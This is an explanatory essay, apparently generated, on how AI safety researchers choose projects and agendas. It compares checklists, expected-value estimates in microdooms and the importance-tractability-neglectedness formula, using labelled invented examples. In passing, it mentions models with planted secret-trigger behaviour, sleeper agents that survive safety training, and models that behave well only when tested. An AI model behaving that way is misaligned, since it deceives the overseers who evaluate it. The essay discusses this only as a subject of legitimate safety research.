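# Choosing a research agenda in AI safety: checklists compared with expected-value analysis

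## What is being chosen, and what makes one choice better than another?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing large, unintended harm. It includes studying how trained models work internally (interpretability), testing models for dangerous abilities, and finding ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them (scalable oversight). Nobody has direct evidence about which parts of this work will matter most. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) lists that uncertainty among the field's bottlenecks, along with shortages of money and skilled researchers. Some people deal with it by working through a short list of questions. Others score their options on a few criteria, or build a numerical model of how much each option would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

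### Three decisions

Advice for safety researchers often conflates three decisions: whether to enter the field, which research agenda to spend years on, and which project to do next.

Students and people in related jobs, such as software engineering, choose between entering the field and pursuing another career. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, thinks technical safety research may be the highest-impact path for people it suits, and gives personal fit the most weight. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, adds that great work in policy or security probably beats mediocre technical work, because a few people account for most of the impact.

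A research agenda is a line of work that people pursue over years through many projects, and its boundaries are vague. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, says in its *Methodology* that projects can form an agenda because they share similar methods, similar aims or a circle of collaborators. Its examples range from Anthropic's Circuits work, a tightly organised effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, to "iterative alignment", in which hundreds of people with no leader adjust models' behaviour through further training.

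Research leads and funders choose agendas most deliberately. Rogers-Smith distinguishes leads, who add value mainly by choosing and running good projects, from contributors, who add it mainly by carrying projects out quickly. Contributors still choose an agenda in practice when they choose an employer. Funders commit money rather than years of work, which is why O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve.

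A project is a piece of research with a question, a method and an end, usually weeks or months away. Leads often choose projects, and so do fellows on mentoring programmes for new researchers. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) contains a checklist that one such fellow uses to choose projects.

A reason that settles one of these decisions can be useless for another. An estimate that one more safety researcher does a great deal of good may persuade someone to enter the field, but it doesn't help them choose between interpretability and oversight. Rogers-Smith tells students who want their first research experience not to worry about whether the topic helps with alignment, and to pick something that interests their supervisor, since that brings more feedback. The value of such a project lies in the projects that come after it, so it would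 look like a waste if judged by its direct effect on risk. Some mistakes also take up more time than others. A bad project wastes a few months, whereas 80,000 Hours estimates that a doctorate, the usual training for people who want to set an agenda, takes four to six years.

### The options

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) shows how wide the choice is. A planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song drafted a text from the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen earlier lists of priorities. More than a hundred participants from 11 countries, including academics, government officials and staff of AI developers, then met in Singapore in April 2025. Their comments shaped the draft into a statement of broad agreement on technical research. It does not cover policy research.

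The document has three parts. Risk assessment covers ways of finding out how dangerous a system is, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without one. Development covers building trustworthy systems, from specifying what a system should do to checking that it does so, and includes both interpretability and mathematical proof. Control covers what people can do once a system exists, which includes monitoring it, switching it off, using weaker systems to oversee it, and preparing society for failures. Each part contains many research directions, several of them large enough to occupy a researcher for a whole career.

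O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of the overviews they reviewed, including this one, tries to rank research directions. They worry that funders and newcomers will drift towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, crowding out less familiar work that would do more good. The omission probably reflects the need for agreement, since rival companies and governments can accept a list more easily than a ranking.

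After a second meeting, in May 2026, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They also singled out some directions as critical, including safeguards for models that anyone can download and tests that still work when a model can recognise them. But the directions that experts judged most urgent span seven policy areas, from cyber attacks to child safety, with several in each, so a person choosing what to work on still has most of the options open.

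The *Shallow review* gives a finer breakdown, listing about 70 agendas with a line or two on the aim of each, partly to show new researchers their options. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. They leave out misuse and societal resilience, which the Singapore participants include, so the two lists give researchers different options to compare.

### What makes one option better

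Research reduces risk only through later events, and a theory of change is the chain of steps by which a result should lead to lower risk. The review's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* gives a short one, in which researchers apply lightweight interpretability tools to concrete problems, this quickly yields ways to monitor and control models, and those help with real safety problems such as detecting hidden goals. The full chain also requires that the tool work, that a developer use it, that it catch something other checks would have missed, and that the developer respond well. The whole chain is less likely to hold than its least likely step, so a researcher who looks only at the first step, which contains the interesting technical problem, will overrate the project.

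The far end of the chain is existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of this as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent ruin of its prospects. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures work against it in microdooms. One microdoom is an absolute reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe, so it would lower a risk of 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, one microdoom is equivalent to saving about 8,000 of them in expectation, not counting future generations. A commenter on the checklist by Orpheus16 and danesherbs thought a microdoom sounded like a lot for one person's project and suggested using the nanodoom, which is a thousandth of a microdoom.

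An invented example shows how to count in this unit. A researcher has a year free and can join one of two groups. The first has ten people, who build detectors for hidden goals in AI models and can together expect to avert 50 microdooms. If she joined them, she would have a one-in-ten chance of finding a method worth 10 microdooms and would otherwise find nothing. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so the expected value of her year there is

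0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 microdoom.

The second group has two people, who design safety audits and can expect to avert 4 microdooms. If she joined them, she would have an even chance of producing an audit that would avert 4 microdooms or producing nothing, so she could expect to avert 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 microdooms.

The detector group does far more good in total, but her decision should depend on marginal value, the value that one more unit of work adds to the work already under way. A year of her time adds twice as much to the audits as to the detectors.

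Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose now that the audit group can fund only one post, and that if she turned it down, a runner-up would take it and avert 1.5 microdooms. Nobody would fill her place among the detector builders. Taking the audit post then adds only 0.5 microdooms, so building detectors again has the greater impact. But if she takes the audit post and the runner-up spends the year on other safety work that averts 1 microdoom and would not otherwise happen, her impact rises to 1.5.

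| Measure, in microdooms | Detectors | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Group's total with her in it | 51 | 6 |
| Marginal value of her year | 1 | 2 |
| Counterfactual impact, ignoring what the runner-up does next | 1 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual impact, counting the runner-up's other safety work | 1 | 1.5 |

Which group is better changes with every row. She wants to know the counterfactual impact, which is also the hardest figure to estimate because the chain of people who take one another's places has no natural end.

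The gap between total and marginal value appears in real priority lists. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents an agenda that the security company Irregular wrote in 2026 with RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The agenda has separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective items are groundwork, such as shared assessment protocols and incident response practices, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. Cost-effectiveness is not quite the same as marginal value, but the cost-effectiveness list is the better starting point for someone with one year or one grant.

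### From judgement to numerical model

Methods for choosing a research agenda differ in how much of the reasoning a person writes down. Unaided judgement involves the least writing. For example, a student takes the project that a supervisor proposes, or the one that feels most promising. A checklist adds a fixed set of questions that the researcher asks about every option, usually without weighting them.

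With a scoring model, the researcher rates each option on several criteria and adds or multiplies the ratings. O'Brien and colleagues built one from the answers of 53 experts, who each rated the areas they knew from a list of 105. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce severe harm (importance), and that spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability). Multiplying the two averages gives the area's "promise". The top area, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25 out of 25, though this is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. The better-known formula of importance, tractability and neglectedness also accounts for how crowded an area already is.

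In the most quantitative approach, the analyst puts probabilities and effect sizes into a numerical model and calculates an answer in units such as microdooms.

Checklists, expected-value analyses and hunches are all ways of estimating one quantity, the counterfactual expected value of the work. A student may follow a hunch without estimating anything explicitly, but the hunch is a good guide only to the extent that it tracks this value. Each question on a checklist addresses part of it. For example, whether a mentor has time for the project affects its chance of success, and whether another team would do the work anyway affects how much difference the project would make.

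The methods differ in what they leave implicit. Someone using a checklist never has to say how much good mentoring is worth against a shaky theory of change, but their choice of project implies an answer. Someone who scores projects states that trade-off in the arithmetic, but not how much a score of 4 out of 5 reduces risk. Someone who builds a numerical model has to state that too, and leaves implicit only what they omit from the model. The LessWrong post on microdooms includes a warning that its models are "extremely naive and simple". Writing more down makes errors easier for other people to find but does little to reduce them, because the probabilities in a spreadsheet are still based on hunches.

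### An outcome without feedback

Research agendas cannot be compared by counting the catastrophes they avert, as a doctor might compare two drugs by counting recoveries. If an existential catastrophe never happens, nobody will be able to tell whose research prevented it, or whether it was ever going to happen. The effects are also too small to measure. Even an observer who could rerun history would need to do so hundreds of billions of times to tell a 10 per cent risk from one that is a single microdoom lower.

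Researchers do get feedback on the early links of the chain. A team that builds a detector can test whether it detects anything, and can create the test cases itself. The 2025 Singapore document describes "model organisms", AI models in which researchers deliberately plant a flaw, such as harmful behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger, to see whether a safety method finds it. Theorists get very little feedback of this kind, which is why Rogers-Smith wants especially good judgement from people who lead theoretical work.

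Real incidents are another source of evidence. The 2026 Singapore document reports steep growth in the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and sexual abuse material, and a researcher who works on either problem can check whether the numbers fall. The document also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is as much a reason to get companies to adopt those methods as to do new research. Researchers can only guess whether a remedy for present harms would work against a far more capable system, and 80,000 Hours reports that people in the field strongly disagree about such guesses.

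Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The 2025 Singapore document takes up an "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*: people who act early against an emerging risk may waste their effort, and people who wait for clear proof may be too late. Anyone choosing an agenda faces the same dilemma, and the time needed for training makes it worse. A student who waited for clear evidence before starting a doctorate would be ready to lead research four to six years after it was needed.

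## What do alignment researchers' checklists ask, and where do they mislead?

Most questions on alignment researchers' published checklists cover things that researchers can check before they start a project, such as whether its question is clear, whether they can afford it and whether they could drop it. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The checklists help more with choosing a project than with choosing an agenda.

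### Sherburn's 11 questions

The 11 heuristics that Orpheus16 and danesherbs posted in January 2023 are those of Dane Sherburn, who had been a fellow at SERI MATS (now MATS), one of the mentoring programmes for new researchers. Sherburn gives no weights and no rule for combining the answers, but his questions fit the parts of an expected-value calculation. For a single project, that calculation looks roughly like this:

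value per month = (chance of success × benefit if it succeeds − expected harm) ÷ months of work

A researcher who can drop a failing project early spends fewer months on it, so freedom to switch also raises the value.

| Part of the calculation | Sherburn's questions, shortened |
|---|---|
| Size of benefit | Is there a believable story in which this reduces existential risk? |
| Chance of success | Can I explain the question in a few sentences? Could the results change my mind? Can a mentor guide me? Will I get the data, models and money? Does it excite me? |
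| Cost | How quickly can I run experiments? How long must I wait for resources? How long will the project take? |
| Possible harm | Could it make AI more capable, or increase the risk? |
| Freedom to switch | How soon will I get feedback? How easily could I leave? |

For the first question, Sherburn thinks it would be better still to build a rough numerical model of the microdooms the project would avert. Anyone who did that would have an expected-value estimate before reaching the second question, and would need most of the other questions only to check the model's figures.

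Sherburn judges whether an experiment is relevant by imagining the possible results and considering whether any would change his beliefs. A researcher who is already 95 per cent sure of the result will probably learn little from the experiment, however well it runs. Excitement affects the chance of success, because bored researchers tend to do worse work.

The questions about time and money can settle a choice by themselves. Sherburn suggests looking for a way to use an existing model without further training, which could make experiments 10 to 100 times faster. According to *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow's account of the programme from January to March 2026, MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing. A few fellows who used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good behaviour, spent more than $40,000 in three months.

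Early feedback and the freedom to leave a project are much more useful together than apart. Feedback in the first week lets a researcher fix mistakes, but someone who has promised a mentor six months of work can't respond to it by dropping a bad idea. Being free to leave at any time helps little if the first sign of failure comes in the sixth month.

### How Ethan Perez picks projects

Ethan Perez describes a looser method in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), an interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni. Perez is a researcher at Anthropic who also works with fellows from MATS and similar programmes. Sometimes he starts with a problem and looks for an approach to it, which he calls working top-down. At other times he works bottom-up, starting with a technique or a surprising result and finding out as he goes what problem it might help with.

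Perez's example of bottom-up work concerns situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is training it, testing it or using it for real. A model with this ability could behave well only in tests. Perez thought of a question that might draw an interesting response, tried it on some models and found that it did. He had read only a little about the subject and had not ranked it against others. When an idea like this looks promising, he writes up roughly a day's worth of experiments, explains why they matter, and asks people inside and outside Anthropic for comments before deciding whether to continue.

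Perez's work on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to make them misbehave, combined the top-down and bottom-up approaches. He chose the topic top-down because he expected such attacks to do serious damage soon, but let early experiments guide the choice of method, such as whether to train the model to resist attacks or add a separate monitor. He finds bottom-up work most productive just after a more capable generation of models appears, when nobody has yet tried the easy experiments. Top-down choice matters more when developers have to solve particular safety problems before they can safely build stronger models.

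Before committing to a project, he often writes a two-page document that sets out the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects, and to others who know how hard the experiments would be. Often the most useful comment is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful.

The red flags Perez mentions are mostly about speed. One is a round of experiments that takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and read the results in the morning. A round that takes more than a week is worse, and so is a project that needs a month of preparation before its first experiment. He allows exceptions for very good ideas. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, may have been such an idea, although he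 guesses that its first experiments took skilled staff many months.

Perez advises junior researchers to run one project at a time. Every project takes a fixed number of hours each week for reading, meetings and keeping track of the code, and newcomers to the field need more of these hours. He roughly estimates that a beginner who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, while one who spends 30 gets about 10 useful hours. Someone who works 60 hours does better still, because the whole project is fresh in their mind. A beginner who splits a normal week between two projects could therefore spend the fixed hours on both and finish neither.

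That makes it harder to know when to stop. Perez describes a common trap in which a researcher keeps working on a project that makes some progress but never produces a clear result, because the work still seems useful. He compares the project with his best alternative. He once had contractors writing test questions for models as a side project, with about a week between batches. Over one weekend he tried having language models write the questions, got hundreds of tests, and dropped his main project for this one. He tells beginners to keep track of their alternatives by talking to people and writing quick two-page plans, and to pause their main project for a week if one of the plans looks much better.

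### Would someone else have done it anyway?

A commenter under the interview argued that Perez was a poor example to follow because he starts from whatever seems quick and easy and pays attention to what other people are talking about. The commenter thought this approach would reliably produce papers but have almost no counterfactual impact, because someone else would probably have done similar work.

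Perez replied that his approach suits people who think some existing agendas are promising but short of good work, because a researcher who works quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that it is the wrong approach for people who think the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve. He added that he sometimes starts from the goal and reasons backwards, as in his work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training failed to remove. He suspected that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out.

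Neither side gave evidence on that point. O'Brien and colleagues report a shortage of skilled researchers, which gives Perez some support but only partly answers the objection. When researchers are scarce, hard and slow projects are more likely to go undone than easy ones, and Perez's red flags steer him towards easy ones. His best reply is that few alignment researchers worked on language models around the time of GPT-3, so even obvious experiments went undone.

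That is less true now. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* describes having AI agents write the code and running 32 processors for half an hour instead of two for eight hours, which uses the same amount of computing. The limit was the researcher's own attention. Two agents could work on separate experiments at once, but when the researcher tried four, every experiment had a critical logical flaw. If most researchers can now get an experiment running in an afternoon, an idea that is merely quick to test will more often occur to several people at once. The commenter's objection is probably stronger today than in 2024.

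### A questionnaire about existential risk

Sherburn asks one question about a project's benefit. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) has a whole questionnaire about it, the X-Risk Sheet, which is designed to help researchers analyse how their own papers affect existential risk. Seven of its 15 questions need a written answer. The other eight have a box to tick, and a tick is a warning sign. No single answer decides whether the work reduces existential risk.

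The first eight questions cover the effect on future AI systems. The researcher names the dangers that the work directly addresses and describes a future in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life. The researcher then ticks boxes for weaknesses such as strong theoretical assumptions, dependence on reliable human supervisors, and a large reduction in capability or profit. Researchers can easily overlook this last weakness when they explain how their work will have an impact, but companies may avoid a safety method that makes their products worse unless regulation requires it. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick this box for a paper on adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it. The technique makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train, and most classifiers in practical use don't use it.

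Another six questions deal with capabilities externalities, the side effects of safety research that make AI systems more powerful. The researcher has to describe how the work could speed up dangerous progress, then tick a box if, for example, it helps with planning or general efficiency. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measuring the effect. For example, ordinary image classifiers get better at spotting anomalies, meaning inputs unlike their training data, as they get more accurate. A method that improves anomaly detection only by raising accuracy may therefore make the model no safer than its accuracy would predict. Better detection with no change in accuracy is a clearer gain. This is a much firmer test than Sherburn's question about harm, but a researcher can run it only once there is a method to measure.

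Newer checklists are hard to find. LessWrong's *Research Taste* (2025), an index of the forum's posts on how researchers find productive lines of work, has no entry from 2025 or 2026 whose title suggests a checklist for choosing projects. Some fellows have instead written about how their own choices went.

### Three projects in three weeks

*How (not) to choose a research project* describes three weeks that Garrett, Chu and Johannes spent at SERI MATS with their mentor, John Wentworth. They wanted to find the most important problem in alignment and work on it. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew arrows down to the problems that make it hard, and then did the same for each of those problems. To avoid copying other people's ideas, they didn't look at existing research first.

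Many branches ended at the lack of a precise definition for some important concept, such as agency. So the fellows' first project was to find a general method for defining vague concepts. They planned to have people try the method on simple concepts, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile. Wentworth called it the best project he had heard so far. The fellows dropped it after reading a book on probability theory and talking to another researcher.

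Next they wanted to develop a better version of information theory, the mathematics of measuring information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment. They didn't have a good one and dropped that project too. Their third idea was to study how reinforcement learning changes the weights inside a language model, hoping to learn what makes a system pursue goals. They were still happy with this idea when they wrote their account. A commenter, however, thought goal-pursuit was too complex to pick out from all the other changes and suggested starting with much smaller models.

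Sherburn's list would have revealed some of this, because the first project offered slow, indirect feedback. The fellows could test their method only by watching people use it. But the project would have done well on mentorship and excitement, and the mentor's praise could easily have outweighed the rest. In a footnote, the fellows explain that theirs was among the first projects in the group that Wentworth looked at, and that the others were even worse. They took his praise to mean the project was good, when he meant only that it was better than the few others he had seen. Anyone who uses a checklist to compare only two or three ideas can make the same mistake.

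The fellows finished with 12 heuristics of their own. Several match Sherburn's, including fast feedback and working on something interesting. The fellows also prefer experiments that produce a lot of information to ones that give a single number or a yes or no, and they want to learn something even if their hypothesis is wrong. They stopped looking for the single most important problem, and now think beginners should list several very important problems and work on whichever one they have a clever idea for.

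They had changed their minds twice in three weeks and lost little by doing so. Time spent choosing varies a lot even within MATS. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* reports that its author's team spent about five of its 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments, whereas most teams seemed to spend no more than two.

### No weights

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two invented projects. One is a small tool for inspecting training data, which would take three months, has an 80 per cent chance of working and would avert 1 nanodoom. It does well on every one of Sherburn's questions except the first, because its effect on existential risk is slight. The other is a new method for detecting hidden goals. It would take nine months, give little early feedback and need money she doesn't have yet, so it does badly on about half the list. It has only a 10 per cent chance of working, but would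 then avert 40 nanodooms. Leaving harm aside, the values are

tool: 0.8 × 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27 nanodooms per month

detector: 0.1 × 40 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44 nanodooms per month.

If she counts good answers, she will choose the tool. But the detector is the better choice if it would avert more than 24 nanodooms, and she can't find out whether it would by counting good answers. Benefit and chance of success multiply, so a very low figure for either can make a project a poor choice even if it looks good in every other way. Counting also credits speed three times, under feedback, efficiency and timespan. Scoring models can double-count in the same way.

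Sherburn doesn't tell readers to count their 11 answers, but the list doesn't give weights for them either. An experienced researcher could weigh them using judgement, or what *My Research Process* calls "research taste" (the intuitions that guide decisions with no obvious right answer, including the choice of problem). According to that post, taste is largely learned. Beginners have had the least time to learn it, so they are the least able to weigh the answers, which is the hardest part of using the list.

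A simple fix is to use some of the questions to rule out projects. The researcher drops any project that has no credible benefit, could do serious harm, or depends on a model she can't get. For each remaining project, she guesses the benefit, the chance of success and how many months it would take, and uses the other questions to correct those guesses. Her guesses can be badly wrong without affecting her choice, as long as they are wrong by a similar factor for every project.

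### Stories that are too easy to believe

A story can sound believable because each of its steps does, even when the whole story is unlikely. If a project has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Yonatan Cale, commenting on the post by Orpheus16 and danesherbs, asked for an example of a believable story. Nobody in the thread gave one, so readers have to decide for themselves how believable a story must be.

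A longer form doesn't solve the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their questionnaire for five papers as examples, at least two of which they had helped to write, and they present all five as reducing existential risk. They do include counterarguments. For a paper on anomaly detection, they mention that the technique could help totalitarian governments, but judge that the benefits outweigh this. But without an example of a paper that fails, readers can't easily tell what a bad set of answers would look like.

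The better fix is to have someone else ask the question. The fellows' second project lasted until Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example, and Perez sends out his two-page plans for much the same reason. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* suggests an exercise that people can do alone. They imagine that the project produces a strong and unexpected result, then work out whether it should change what anyone important does. Researchers may prefer to argue about whether the research will succeed, but the exercise assumes that it does, which leaves the question of whether success would matter.

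Researchers can also use numbers to test their story of how a project would reduce risk. WilliamKiely, the commenter who suggested using nanodooms, recalled an estimate that it would be worth spending up to about $100 million to reduce existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, or about $1 million per microdoom. At that price, a three-month project that costs $30,000 in pay and computing would have to avert 30 nanodooms to be worth funding. Few people could defend an exact figure for their project, but they might notice that their story doesn't support anything close to 30.

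Asking for a story about how research would prevent a catastrophe can also undervalue good work. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring all research to have a direct link to a particular failure. Experts on industrial accidents have largely given up looking for a single root cause, because accidents in complex systems come from many interacting factors, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to work faster. A researcher who makes a safety feature cheaper, or creates a benchmark that gets others working on a problem, may slightly reduce many risks without being able to describe a specific catastrophe the work would prevent. The X-Risk Sheet has a separate question for such indirect effects, and anyone using Sherburn's list could add it. But researchers can claim that almost any project improves safety culture, so they should still have to name who would behave differently.

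### Slow work

Nearly every checklist favours fast feedback. Sherburn hopes for it within the first week or even the first day, Perez wants experiments that finish overnight, and the X-Risk Sheet has a warning box for results that depend on strong theoretical assumptions. Theoretical work does badly on all three of these tests, since a mathematician who spends a year looking for the right definition of a goal may have no results until the end.

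If many researchers use similar checklists, they will all avoid the same projects. Slow projects will then have too few people, which makes an extra year of work on them more valuable. Funders may add to the shortage because, as a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* points out, it is hard to decide whom to fund when good work stays hard to understand for years. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* tells readers they will have to find their own way of working, since the few people who do real alignment research work in quite different ways. A standard checklist drawn from quick experiments on language models is unlikely to suit those readers.

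Theoretical work does deserve some of the penalty, though. The fellows' first two projects were theoretical, and both were bad. They found this out quickly only because they talked to critics. A theorist without critics can stay wrong for much longer than someone whose experiment fails overnight.

Theorists can replace experimental feedback with other kinds. Perez says that his style fits conceptual work less well, because a researcher can't learn from experiments which question is worth asking. Before the sleeper agents project, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kinds of flawed model would be worth building. A theorist could also set a deadline for a worked example or a proof of a simple case, and show it to someone who expects the approach to fail. Sherburn's question about feedback would then become how soon the researcher could discover a serious mistake, and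 a year-long theoretical project can have a good answer to that.

### The missing question

None of Sherburn's 11 questions is about who else would do the project, so a researcher could answer all of them perfectly and still spend three months on work that another team is about to publish. Garrett and colleagues come close with a heuristic about exploiting "market inefficiencies", meaning neglected work. But they admit that almost all of alignment could count as neglected, so the heuristic is a weak guide to choosing between alignment projects.

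In the X-Risk Sheet, the question that Hendrycks and Mazeika call counterfactual impact is about competition from future AI. The researcher ticks a box if no practical system could ever do much better than people at the task, because an AI with human-level abilities might then make the research obsolete. The main text advises against working on crowded problems, but none of the 15 questions covers crowding.

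One of their completed sheets does use counterfactual reasoning, but to excuse a harm. To run experiments for a paper on moral behaviour in text games, Hendrycks, Mazeika and their co-authors made a popular software library generate text more efficiently, which helps capabilities research. They left the relevant box unticked, partly because other tools already gave similar speedups, so their change made little difference. That is reasonable, but the same test should apply to benefits. A safety method should count for less if someone else has already built it or soon will.

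Published papers don't always show who is working on what. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* describes having two good ideas that other people were already pursuing, and finding out only by chatting to other fellows over dinner. Perez recommends a half-hour call with any team that seems to be doing similar work. In his experience, the other team is almost always working on a somewhat different problem, and both can carry on. If the problem is the same and the other team has made progress, he suggests joining them or switching to something else.

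So the list needs a twelfth question: if I don't do this, who will, and when? Timing matters because someone else would often do the work later. If another team would get the same result six months afterwards, the researcher only brings it forward by six months, which could be worth a lot for a method that developers need now and very little for one they won't use for years. If nobody else would ever do the project, others may have looked at it and rejected it, so it is worth asking them why.

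People outside the main research centres will find this question the hardest to answer. The MATS account describes coming from a country with only a handful of AI safety researchers and not realising how important it was to know what other groups were doing. Someone in that position could post a two-page plan publicly before starting. If another team is already doing the work, there is a fair chance that a member or a member's friend will see the plan and get in touch.

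## How do importance, tractability and neglectedness turn a list into a score?

Sherburn's checklist has no question about crowding, but the best-known scoring model in this area includes it as a factor. The model, ITN, multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness to estimate marginal value. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 to help a funder choose between causes, according to *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors exact units in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted his version.

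### The formula

importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra person. A funder can use an extra dollar instead of an extra person.

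Suppose two research agendas differ only in that one has 20 researchers and the other has 400. Solving either problem would avert 10,000 microdooms, or one percentage point of existential risk, so solving 1 per cent of it would avert 100. In both, 1 per cent more researchers would solve another 0.02 per cent of the problem. One new researcher is a 5 per cent increase for the group of 20 but only a 0.25 per cent increase for the group of 400.

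small agenda: 100 × 0.02 × 5 = 10 microdooms

large agenda: 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5 microdooms

One more person is worth 20 times as much in the smaller agenda, because it has a twentieth of the people.

There is a shorter way to write the same thing. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, p the share of it solved so far, and r the resources spent. One more unit of resources is then worth

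I × dp/dr

where dp/dr is the slope of the curve of progress against resources. ITN splits that slope in two:

dp/dr = (r × dp/dr) × (1/r)

The first bracket is tractability, and 1/r is neglectedness. For the small agenda, this gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 1/20 = 10 microdooms, as before.

The example gave both agendas the same tractability despite their different sizes. That is right only if r × dp/dr stays constant as r grows, which happens when progress follows the logarithm of resources: p = a + k ln r, with a slope of k/r. Every doubling of resources then solves the same additional share of the problem, here about 1.4 per cent. Anyone who treats tractability as fixed, however many people work on a problem, is assuming logarithmic returns.

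People rarely know any of these figures to within a factor of ten. For rough estimates, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* provides scales on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. A problem that accounts for one percentage point of existential risk gets 14 points for importance. If doubling the effort would solve 1 per cent of it, it gets 4 for tractability. A field with ten full-time staff gets 10 for neglectedness, and loses two points for every tenfold increase in staff. On these scales the small agenda scores about 27.7 and the large one about 25.1.

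80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a gap of four points or more, which is a hundredfold difference, and considers a gap of three or less a close call. The 20-fold advantage in the example is only 2.6 points, so by that rule a researcher shouldn't choose the smaller agenda on its score alone. The rule seems sensible here because the whole advantage depends on the shape of one curve.

### Are returns logarithmic?

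In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns by treating a research field as a collection of separate problems. He assumes that their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are, on average, no more valuable than easy ones. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take 100 months. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 months on the first ten problems, 100 months on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten, and each set of ten brings the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in effort therefore produces about the same progress.

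Some real fields fit this pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern.

The derivation fails at the beginning of a field, though, and many AI safety agendas are young. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. The study counted leading contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. If both invented agendas followed the same square-root curve, one more person would be worth about 4.5 times (√20) as much in the smaller one. That still favours the smaller agenda, but a moderate difference in tractability could cancel the advantage.

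Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others. *Against neglectedness* makes such cases, which it calls clustered value problems, a main objection to ITN. In these problems, almost none of the benefit arrives until the last piece is in place. One of its examples is building an AI that is safe only if every part of the design is right. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, each hour of that work is equally valuable, however many people have already contributed.

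The best reply is that nobody knows how much work the solution will take. If it might need 100 researcher-years or 100,000, and every order of magnitude in between seems equally likely, then each doubling of effort has the same chance of reaching the answer. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though actual returns come all at once. This reply gets weaker as people learn more about the problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, it was obvious that going from $1 million to $2 million would not vaccinate the world, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might.

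### An agenda that is too small

A minimum team size can reverse the ranking. Suppose both agendas depend on very large experiments, and fewer than 50 people can't produce anything useful. The agenda with 400 people is well past that minimum, so another researcher there is still worth 0.5 microdooms. A twenty-first person in the 20-person agenda adds nothing, because the slope dp/dr is zero at that size.

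She might still be right to join the small agenda if others are likely to follow. Suppose it would avert 200 microdooms once it had 50 people. If her joining has a 1 per cent chance of deciding whether it ever reaches that size, her expected contribution is 2 microdooms, four times what she could avert in the large agenda. The two choices are equal if the chance is 0.25 per cent. She would do better to ask the agenda's leaders how they plan to recruit another 29 people than to refine her estimate of its tractability.

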